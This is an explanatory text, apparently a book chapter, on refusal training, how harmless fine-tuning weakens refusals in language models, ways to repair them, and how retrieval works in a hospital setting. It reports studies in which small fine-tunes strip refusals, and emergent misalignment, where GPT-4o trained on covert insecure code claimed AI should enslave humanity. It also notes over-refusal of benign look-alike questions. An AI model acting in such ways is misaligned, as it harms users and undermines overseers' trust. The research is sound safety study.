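The last two rows come from a revised set of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered scores by two points on average, so the revision can't explain the improvement over the year. It is unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from training models to abstain and how much from greater knowledge.

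Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, about nine percentage points more than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also answered about 17 percentage points more of them wrongly. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the instructions didn't mention such a penalty and Claude might have abstained more if they had. The results also don't show how many of the questions Gemini declined it would have answered correctly. To find out, a tester would have to make it answer them.

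Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. This rate is a poor measure by itself. In September 2026, the model listed with the lowest rate, 1%, had only about one billion weights, and a model that small can't know much. The rate also rises when a model that makes some errors correctly answers a question it previously declined to answer, because the denominator shrinks while the number of wrong answers stays the same.

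The company's main index, which ranks models on overall ability, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change to mainstream scoring, although 5% is a small incentive. A hospital would also need results for its own field, because when the test launched, the leading models in its six fields came from three different companies.

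## Training a model to refuse, and what later fine-tuning does to refusals

A model trained to abstain when it is unsure can still give correct answers to people who would use them to do harm, so developers train refusals separately. A hospital that later fine-tunes the model on harmless questions about doses can weaken those refusals without noticing, because neither its training data nor its accuracy tests contain harmful requests.

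### How developers train refusals

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. This can take only a few hundred examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples, and its unsafe-response rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 6.2% to zero. A model that sees only refusals may learn to refuse any request that mentions a lethal dose, so developers usually add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with proper answers.

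In preference training, a refusal to a harmful request is the preferred answer A in the DPO formula, and a harmful reply is B. The result depends on what the pairs contain. HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, is often used for safety training, but Paramkusham (2026) points out in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* that most of its preferred responses are helpful answers, not refusals. After fine-tuning on those preferred responses alone, Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, failed to refuse 24.5% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%.

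Both methods leave the rules implicit in thousands of examples. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote the rules down. Their model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers use its choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. People write the principles but don't have to label each harmful answer. To change a rule, a developer can edit a sentence and repeat the training.

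OpenAI's version teaches the model to reason about the rules before it answers. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) gave a model the relevant safety policy with each request and had it write out its reasoning. They kept the examples that a second model judged to follow the policy well, removed the policy from the prompts, and fine-tuned on the resulting examples, so the model had to learn the policy rather than read it in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, with a judge model that was given the policy. Reasoning about the policy could help the model recognise that a nurse who asks about a lethal dose means no harm.

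Even so, a choice between answering and refusing is crude for a question with both good and bad uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, reward the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy. A model trained this way could tell the nurse at what level an overdose needs treatment and leave out anything that would help a poisoner avoid detection.

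### Why refusals depend on the first few words

Safety training seems to change mainly the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the token probabilities of safety-trained chat models with those of their base models. On harmful requests, the probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

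A base model has already learned from its pre-training text how refusals continue. When Qi and colleagues began the Llama 2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from about 69% to 2% without any safety training. Safety training can therefore reduce its loss mostly by making such an opening likely, and changing the rest of the answer would reduce the loss little further. This leaves little to stop a model from completing a harmful answer once it has begun to comply.

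Harmless fine-tuning affects the same few tokens. Each of the hospital's examples begins with an answer, such as "40 milligrams", so training on them makes an immediate answer more likely and an apology less likely. Guo and colleagues looked for this effect inside Llama 3.1 8B. When the fine-tuned model received a harmful request, refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but words that begin a compliant answer overtook them.

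They then started the fine-tuned model's answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights. The unsafe-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version that had received extensive refusal training beforehand, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received little. This is good evidence that the model could still recognise a harmful request. Guo and colleagues also copied internal values from the original model into the fine-tuned one, and the final layer's values alone restored 97% of its preference for refusing. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the final layer's values almost completely determine the next token, wherever in the network the damage occurred.

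Qi and colleagues studied chat models that answer immediately. A model that reasons about a policy writes a long passage before its answer, so its refusals may depend less on the opening words.

### What harmless fine-tuning does

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with machine-written answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on deliberately harmful examples can remove refusals more thoroughly.

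Guo and colleagues found much larger losses from much less data. They fine-tuned two newer models on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives each model's unsafe-response rate on HEx-PHI, then its score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe | Llama: MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: unsafe | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
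| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The second row is alarming because just 25 updates to the weights destroyed most of the model's refusals. The model saw each of the 100 examples five times, in batches of 20. Guo and colleagues emphasise that knowledge suffered much less than safety, but Llama still lost almost 14 points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples it scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No hospital would use a model with that score, so its unsafe-response rate hardly matters.

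Fine-tuning is a particular concern when it removes a model's refusals but not its knowledge, because accuracy tests won't detect the change. Qwen lost fewer than five points on MMLU after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, yet it complied with nearly two thirds of the harmful requests. Llama lost about three points after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and its unsafe-response rate rose to seven times the original.

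A perfect safety score before fine-tuning did not protect Llama afterwards. The version that scored zero after training on 256 safety examples rose to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, higher than the version without the extra safety training. A version trained on about 10,000 safety examples also started at zero and rose to 59.6%.

Paramkusham's results are far milder, and the experiment is closer to what a hospital would do. It fine-tuned three models of one to three billion weights on questions from healthcare, law or finance, using LoRA on compressed weights. It covered two kinds of training data, four training methods and three random seeds, for 216 runs. The safety measure was the share of 200 harmful requests that a model did not refuse.

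TinyLlama refused nothing to begin with. For the other two models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share by 3.3 percentage points on average. Healthcare data did the most harm to Gemma-2 2B, raising its share from 1.5% to 11.8%, while legal data changed the share by less than two points for either model. Inserting misleading statements into the training examples made no consistent difference.

Accuracy and safety did not change together, so a developer who checked only one would have learned little about the other. Gemma's score on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA dropped from 53% to 46% after healthcare training. Llama 3.2 1B gained about two points after legal training, while its refusals were almost unchanged.

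*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on when training stops. The researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through the data. The rate of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. By the last pass, both models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A Qwen model with four billion weights, which had answered harmfully 27% of the time before fine-tuning, was usually safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average.

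Nobody has yet explained the recovery, but it suggests that a developer who stops fine-tuning early to protect a model's factual accuracy, as Gekhman and colleagues' results would support, may stop when refusals are weakest.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, report that MedGemma, Google's medical model, refused 99% of unsafe medical questions. On other tests, a mathematics model responded safely to 92% of items and a programming model wrote insecure code 18% of the time. Gan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to specialisation. But they used a different test for each model and give no scores from before specialisation, so the figures don't show that specialist training caused the difference.

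### How the loss is mismeasured

An early version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training had made Llama 3.2 1B fail to refuse 70% of harmful requests. The correct figure was 10%. The scoring program searched the first 600 characters of each answer for phrases such as "I can't", but recognized only straight apostrophes. After fine-tuning, the model often wrote curly ones, so the program counted those refusals as harmful answers. The same flaw had raised the measured failure rate before fine-tuning from 8.5% to 13%.

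The corrected program still checks only whether an answer contains a familiar refusal phrase. It counts a confused or useless reply as a failure to refuse, and it would count an answer that apologised and then gave the harmful information as a refusal.

A classifier that judges the whole answer can also make mistakes. Two of the Canadian datasets train models to answer with a single letter or with one word, true or false. Some models then answered every request this way, so a request for help with a poisoning might get the reply "C". Such a reply is harmless, but Llama Guard, the classifier that judged the answers, labelled many of them unsafe. The Qwen model with eight billion weights appeared to go from 6.8% harmful answers to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but much of that increase reflects its lost ability to write a sentence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend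 measuring the fluency of answers alongside their safety, so that developers can spot such cases.

Measuring refusal is also different from measuring harmlessness. The Canadian team used a second judge that checks only whether a model complied with the request. The compliance rate was usually higher than the rate of harmful answers measured by Llama Guard, because models often responded safely without refusing, for example by explaining the risks. As Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, its compliance rate rose while its rate of harmful answers fell.

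The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion about safety. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored as clearly safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on questions from BeaverTails, with the same judge marking both.

### Why the results differ

Measurement explains part of the disagreement, but a scoring error is unlikely to produce a rise from 6% to 75% in a model that still writes full answers. The size of the weight changes probably explains more. Guo and colleagues got their worst results from full fine-tuning, whereas the two studies with mild results used LoRA. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA with 100 examples, their models refused slightly more than before fine-tuning.

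The learning rate may matter as much as the choice of LoRA. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a Qwen model with eight billion weights on 1,000 harmless examples, chosen because they seemed the most likely to damage its safety, and only 10.7% of its responses were unsafe. They used a tenth of Guo and colleagues' learning rate, but the models and test questions also differed, so the comparison is rough. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) had already reported, in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, that better training settings alone cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. An effect of learning rate would also fit the earlier evidence that aggressive settings make models forget other abilities.

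Gentle methods protect refusals only up to a point. Llama's rise to 44.8% followed LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, while Paramkusham used up to 15,000 and saw little change. One possible reason is that Paramkusham trained only the attention parts of the network, and Guo and colleagues found the sharpest safety-related changes in the late feed-forward parts. The data may also explain the difference, because training on Alpaca teaches a model to comply with instructions of every kind, which is closer to complying with a harmful instruction than answering multiple-choice medical questions is.

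Paramkusham's models may also have lost fewer refusals because they were trained on questions in one layout and tested on harmful requests in another. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned after Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that models keep more of their refusals if developers leave the safety instructions out of the training prompts and add them when the model is in use. If layout has a similar effect, a hospital that uses the same layout in training and on the ward could see a larger loss than Paramkusham measured. Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment, so their relative importance is uncertain.

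### When narrow training changes a model's character

A model that loses its refusals is more likely to comply with harmful requests. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found another failure, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

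The model trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code, but in this version the users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That model behaved normally. The first model seems to have generalised from the apparent intention behind the answers, not from the flaws alone.

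In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got similar results with wrong advice on health, law and other subjects. They traced much of the behaviour to an internal feature that is also active on text by morally dubious characters, and they restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

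False training data can cause a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem. A few misprinted doses probably wouldn't make a model misaligned. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment began to appear when between a quarter and three quarters of the data was wrong, depending on the subject. But a hospital that bought a large set of machine-written medical answers and trained a model on them without checking them could end up with a model that gives malicious answers on other subjects too.

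### Repairing refusals with safety examples

The easiest repair is to train the model on some refusals again. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce the unsafe-response rates of Guo and colleagues' models to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General-knowledge scores mostly held steady, although one version of Llama lost over ten points on a reading test. The quick recovery supports the view that the models had kept the ability to recognise harmful requests.

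A developer can also mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data from the start. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that models became substantially safer when just 3% of the data were safety examples. With too many such examples, the models refused harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, so a hospital using this method would need to test again whether its model answers nurses' questions about overdoses.

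In Paramkusham's experiment, mixing in "safety" text had the opposite effect, raising the share of harmful requests that models didn't refuse by a further 9.6 percentage points on average, and by 45 points for Gemma in healthcare. The text was the mostly helpful half of HH-RLHF, so it taught models to comply. In law and finance, the runs with this text also used more specialist data than the runs without it, which may have contributed. That can't explain the healthcare result, since both used the same 9,502 medical examples. Results also varied widely between runs. Three runs of Gemma on financial data, identical except for the random seed, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of harmful requests.

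DPO on HH-RLHF pairs had no effect in the same experiment. The loss stayed at about 0.69, so the models never learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Combining a separate LoRA add-on for safety with the medical, legal or financial one left refusals nearly unchanged and lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another four points. A dataset's label therefore doesn't reliably show what a model will learn from it, and a developer should check that the dataset contains refusals.

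### Restricting how far the weights can move

SafeLoRA alters the fine-tuning update after training and needs no safety examples. For each weight matrix, software subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained chat model. The difference, V, shows how instruction and safety training together changed that matrix. If ΔW is the update that LoRA learned, SafeLoRA computes

ΔW′ = (VVᵀ/‖V‖) ΔW

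where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is a measure of its overall size. The multiplication keeps most of the update in the directions that the earlier training changed a lot, and shrinks it elsewhere. SafeLoRA uses ΔW′ only in the matrices where it differs from ΔW by more than a set amount. The developer needs the weights of both the base and the chat model, which rules out models that companies offer only as a service.

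Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA, each time picking the most accurate version. Before fine-tuning, 5.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 6.8% of Qwen3 8B's were harmful.

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
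| Llama, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA improved safety in mathematics but reduced it in science, where ordinary LoRA had already left both models safer than before. A developer can instead pick the SafeLoRA version with the fewest harmful answers, but that version may do much worse on the task. For Llama in mathematics, it gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time and scored only 49.7% on the task.

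Regularisation works during training, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts. A weak penalty may not save the refusals, while a strong one can keep the model from learning its new task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, therefore vary it with the estimated risk of each batch of training examples:

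loss = (1 − β) × fine-tuning loss + β × penalty

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

Either a language model that judges answers or a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it generates anything scores the risk, s, from 0 to 1. If the developer lets β range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk gets a β of 0.1 and trains almost normally. At the highest risk, β is 0.9 and the model can hardly change.

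In their main test, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on deliberately harmful data. Ordinary fine-tuning led to unsafe-response rates of about 97%, while their method kept the rates between 2% and 9%. An earlier method with fixed constraints had already achieved 4% to 14%, so varying the penalty was a modest improvement.

This method may not help a hospital much. Both risk estimates would rate its questions about doses as harmless, so the penalty would stay near its minimum during the kind of training that Guo and colleagues found so damaging. Goel and colleagues report that the method also preserves safety on harmless data, but if so, a small constant penalty might work just as well.

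### Choosing safer training examples

Some harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's refusals far more than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that the examples that weakened them most were often lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. Fine-tuning on a hospital formulary may therefore weaken refusals too, because a formulary consists largely of lists and numbers.

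Wang and colleagues give every training example a risk score. They calculate how one training step on that example would change the weights, then measure how similar this change is to two reference directions. The first is the direction the weights move when a model becomes harmful, and the second is the direction they move when it becomes safer. The score is the first similarity minus the second, summed over the network. The changes have to be scaled to equal size first, because otherwise short answers get high scores whether or not they do much damage.

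To test the scores, they ranked a public set of harmless instructions called Dolly and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on five groups of 1,000 examples. From the riskiest group to the safest, the unsafe-response rates were 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%. In ten of twelve such tests, across three models and two datasets, the rate fell with every step down the ranking. Scores calculated on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter one, which reduces the computation needed for large models. An existing reward model that rated each example for safety was less consistent, but it separated the riskiest group from the safest nearly as well, by 44 percentage points on average compared with 50.

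Guo and colleagues had less success with data selection. Choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, according to one earlier method, lowered Llama's unsafe-response rate only from 76.2% to 52.7%. They used full fine-tuning and a high learning rate, and almost any data may make a model less safe under such settings. Wang and colleagues' tests measure only safety. If the riskiest examples in a hospital's data are its dosing tables, leaving them out would defeat the purpose of the training, and rewriting them as sentences might be better.

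### Correcting answers as the model gives them

A hospital that has only the finished model can try to restore refusals without further training. Gan and colleagues' method, CREST, lets the specialist model write the first few words of an answer, then checks the model's internal values for signs of harm. If it finds them, it pushes those values in a safer direction, derived from a general-purpose model with stronger safety training, for the next 50 tokens only.

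Unsafe results fell from 18% to 14% for the programming model and from 8% to 4% for the mathematics model, with almost no change in their accuracy. MedGemma's refusal rate stayed at 99%. An alternative that blends the token probabilities of both models can do more harm than good. With one choice of general model, it made the mathematics model continue writing past the end of its solutions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 28%, although most of the wrong responses contained the right answer earlier in the text.

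## How retrieval from a document collection works

Retrieval gives a nurse the right dose only if a chain of separate programs works, and later steps often can't repair an early mistake.

### Collecting and dating the documents

Software gathers the formulary, guidelines and memos, converts them to plain text, and records each one's title, date and version. The conversion can lose the most important content. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) prepared Wikipedia for search with a program that dropped tables and lists. This did little harm for trivia questions, but the same program would remove most of the doses from a formulary.

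Retrieval can also return outdated versions of a document. Two editions of a guideline may differ in a single number, so both match a question equally well, and software can identify the older one to withdraw only if their dates are recorded. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval on an invented company's 511,959 documents, of which 7.7% are misfiled or are near-copies with outdated facts, to imitate a real archive. Few hospitals have editors to clean up such a collection. *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* (Althobaiti and Jun, 2026) contrasts UpToDate, a medical reference whose content is continuously validated, with current retrieval systems, which lack a formal validation process.

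### Splitting them into passages

Next, software cuts each document into passages, often called chunks, because whole documents would quickly fill the context window. Karpukhin and colleagues used passages of 100 words. Wang and colleagues used passages of 1,200 tokens, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 100 tokens.

Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a formulary gives a maximum dose of 40 milligrams a day and, after a paragraph on side effects, adds "Halve this for patients with weak kidneys." If the split falls between them, a search for the maximum dose may return only the rule. The model then answers "40 milligrams", which the passage supports, for a patient whose maximum is 20.

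Repeating some text between passages helps only when the rule and the exception are close together. Splitting the document at headings is safer. Adding the drug's name to every passage also helps, because the sentence about kidneys doesn't contain it. Karpukhin and colleagues added each article's title to its passages. They found that fixed-length passages worked better than natural paragraphs and that overlap didn't help, but they tested questions with short factual answers, which seldom depend on an exception elsewhere.

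### Building an index

An index lets software search without rereading every passage. For word search, the index records which passages contain a given word and how often it occurs in each one. For search by meaning, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, which the index stores. If a pharmacist corrects a dose in the formulary but nobody updates the index, the search will keep returning the old dose.

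### Searching by words

The search takes the question and returns a fixed number of passages with the highest scores, often five or ten. The standard formula for word search is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. This is the version that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, use at Meta:

BM25 = sum over the question's words of IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length/average length))

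IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. The fraction after it rises with f but never reaches 1, so repeating a word can raise a passage's score only up to a limit. The constant k₁ sets how quickly the effect of repetition levels off, and b sets how much the formula penalises long passages. Typical values are 1.2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

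BM25 fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing.

### Searching by meaning

Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words. One encoder produces a vector q for the question and another produces a vector p for each passage, and the score is their dot product:

sim(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d

Karpukhin and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers. In their example, the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" is answered by a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". The question and the passage use different words, but a trained encoder can give them similar vectors.

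Suppose a nurse searches for "maximum paracetamol dose" in a formulary of 1,000 passages. "Paracetamol" occurs in 10 of them, "maximum" in 200 and "dose" in 500, so their IDF values are 4.56, 1.61 and 0.69. Three invented passages compete:

- **Acetaminophen:** "Acetaminophen: adults should take no more than 4 g in 24 hours."
- **Warfarin:** "Paracetamol can increase the effect of warfarin. Check the warfarin dose in patients who take paracetamol every day."
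- **Ibuprofen:** "Ibuprofen: the maximum dose for adults is 2.4 g a day."

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume all three passages are of average length, so the fraction in BM25 becomes f/(f + 1.2). The warfarin passage contains "paracetamol" twice and "dose" once, so its score is 4.56 × 0.625 + 0.69 × 0.455 = 3.16.

A simplified example of the dense score uses vectors of three numbers, which stand for paracetamol, dose limits and drug interactions. (The numbers in real vectors have no such readable meaning.) The question's vector is (2, 3, 0).

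| Passage | BM25 | Vector | Dense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen | 0 | (2, 3, 0) | 4 + 9 + 0 = 13 |
| Warfarin | 3.16 | (2, 1, 3) | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 |
| Ibuprofen | 1.05 | (1, 3, 0) | 2 + 9 + 0 = 11 |

Acetaminophen is another name for paracetamol, so only the acetaminophen passage answers the question. BM25 ranks that passage last because it shares no words with the question. The dense score ranks it first, but the ibuprofen passage scores almost as high because it gives the same kind of fact about a similar drug. With a slightly worse encoder, the nurse would get the limit for ibuprofen.

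### How the vectors learn

Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them. The contrastive loss for one question is

loss = −ln [e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + sum of e^sim(q, p⁻))]

where p⁺ is the right passage and each p⁻ is a wrong one. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right passage, so this loss has the same form as the next-token loss. In the example, the loss is 0.13. If the ibuprofen passage also scored 13, it would be 0.69, and training would push the two passages' scores apart.

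An encoder learns little from wrong passages that are obviously unrelated to the question, such as a passage about parking rules for a question about paracetamol. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and, for each question, used the right passages for the other 127 as wrong ones. They also added a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer.

### Which search works better

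Karpukhin and colleagues' dense search returned at least one passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 59.1% for BM25. It needed only 1,000 training pairs to outperform BM25. It did better than BM25 on four of the five question sets. The exception was SQuAD, whose question writers were looking at the passage as they wrote and so reused its words.

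Wang and colleagues found the opposite six years later. They kept 500 questions fixed and enlarged the collection from 1,144 documents to all 511,959. Scores for correct and complete answers, out of 100, fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with BM25 and from 58.1 to 29.9 with dense search. The questions contain exact names, and the collection includes passages on the right topic but with the wrong version, date or decision. Dense search tends to rank such passages highly. BM25 still led by 12 points on a sample of paraphrased questions. But the documents were synthetic, and the encoder had only 0.6 billion weights, so a better encoder might narrow the gap.

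A hospital has both problems because nurses use synonyms as well as exact drug names. One solution is to run both searches and add their scores, with a weight that puts them on a common scale. When Karpukhin and colleagues did this, the result on SQuAD rose from 63.2% to 71.5%, but the result on the Google questions fell from 78.4% to 76.6%. Because the best choice depends on the questions, a hospital should test with its own questions.

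One relevant passage may also not be enough to answer a question. In the smallest collection, BM25's top five results included at least one relevant passage for 94.7% of answerable questions, but all the relevant passages for only 56.4%. A nurse who needs both a dose and an exception to it could easily get only one of them.

### Re-ranking the results

A re-ranker takes perhaps 50 passages from the search and returns the best few. It is often a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and a passage together. It can therefore detect that a nurse's question is about paracetamol and the passage is about ibuprofen, whereas dense search must compute each passage's vector before the question is asked. *RocketQA* (2020) describes cross-encoders as more capable but inefficient, which is why developers apply them only to a short list.

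A re-ranker can't recover a passage that the search missed. If the hospital searched with BM25 alone, the acetaminophen passage would score zero and never reach the re-ranker.

### Assembling the input and generating the answer

The software then combines the chosen passages, the question and some instructions into one input. Wang and colleagues told the model to use only the supplied passages, to invent nothing, and to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer. At this step, the software can drop a date or title that would have shown a passage was out of date. It can also run out of room and cut off a passage that states an exception.

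When the model writes its answer, it may misread a number or mix two passages. Guruprakash and Krithika warn that if the search supplied the wrong passage, the model will quote it accurately. The model may also answer from its weights, which can be useful but leaves the answer unsupported by the documents.

In the original version of RAG, the retriever's confidence had a direct effect on the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, calculated the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over the retrieved passages z:

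P(y | x) ≈ sum over z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

P(z | x) comes from the dense scores, and P(y | x, z) is the product of the model's token probabilities given passage z. Suppose the retriever assigns a probability of 0.7 to the current formulary page and 0.3 to an outdated one. The model assigns "40" a probability of 0.9 given the current page and 0.05 given the outdated one. The total probability of "40" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.645.

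A second version takes the sum separately for each token:

P(y | x) ≈ product over i of [sum over z of P(z | x) × P(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)]

One answer can draw on several passages. In an example about Hemingway, the model relied on one passage for the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another for *The Sun Also Rises*. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together, without labels for which passage was right. Training raised the probability of retrieving passages that made the correct answer more likely. They kept the passage encoder fixed because changing it would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly.

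Current systems usually place the retrieved passages one after another in the context window. This needs no joint training and works with any model, including one that a company offers only as a service. The model can also combine passages, for example by halving the 40 milligrams in one because of the kidney warning in another. In both original formulas, the model reads only one passage per calculation, and neither passage alone would lead to 20 milligrams. The drawback is that P(z | x) no longer weights the passages. The retriever's score still determines which passages enter the input, but once there, a doubtful passage looks as authoritative as a good one.

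### Attaching citations

Software can add citations by numbering the passages, asking the model to put a passage number after each claim, and turning the numbers into links, so that the nurse can open the formulary page. But the model generates each number like any other token, so it can cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. Even an accurate citation shows only groundedness, meaning that the cited page supports the claim, and the page itself may contain a misprint.

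### Retrieval during pre-training

Some researchers have built retrieval into the model itself. REALM made retrieval part of pre-training before RAG existed, according to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025). REALM also trained its passage encoder, so it had to refresh the index periodically. RETRO, a later design, reportedly predicted text about as well as networks 25 times its size, because it could look facts up instead of storing them. Developers typically train RETRO from scratch, but they can add its retrieval to an existing pre-trained model.

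### Search directed by the model

A single search often fails when the model needs information from one passage to find the next. In model-directed or agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to answer or search again. For a question about a patient on two drugs, it might look up each drug and then search for their interaction.

Wang and colleagues used the same model and 150 of their questions to compare a single BM25 search with two agents. One agent could list folders, look for exact strings and open files. The other used BM25 and could reword its query or read more of a document.

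| Method | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Tokens per question, largest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 5,800 |
| Agent browsing files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

Browsing worked well in the small collection, but in the largest one the browsing agent found a relevant document for only 39% of the questions, compared with 78% for the agent using BM25. When the browsing agent found one, its answers were better than those from a single search. Repeated search therefore helps most when each search ranks the whole collection.

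Browsing can also reduce accuracy. When the collection didn't contain the answer, systems that searched once usually declined to answer, whereas the browsing agent sometimes gave an unsupported answer.

Yang and colleagues argue that one good query can replace many rounds of searching. Their system has a model predict words that a relevant document would contain, discards any that are absent from the collection or too common, and runs a single BM25 search. For the nurse's question, the model could add "acetaminophen". On 232 hard questions about Wikipedia, this method beat agents that could search for up to 100 turns, but its top 100 results contained only 36% of the relevant pages.

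An agent's harness, the software that runs it, can matter as much as the search method. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) asked agents 116 questions about past conversations. Exact string search generally beat vector search, but scores depended strongly on the harness. In Wang and colleagues' tests of file browsing, the same model scored 86.3 with their own harness and 43.9 with the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A hospital can't assume that a published score will hold for a different product.

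### Long inputs in place of retrieval

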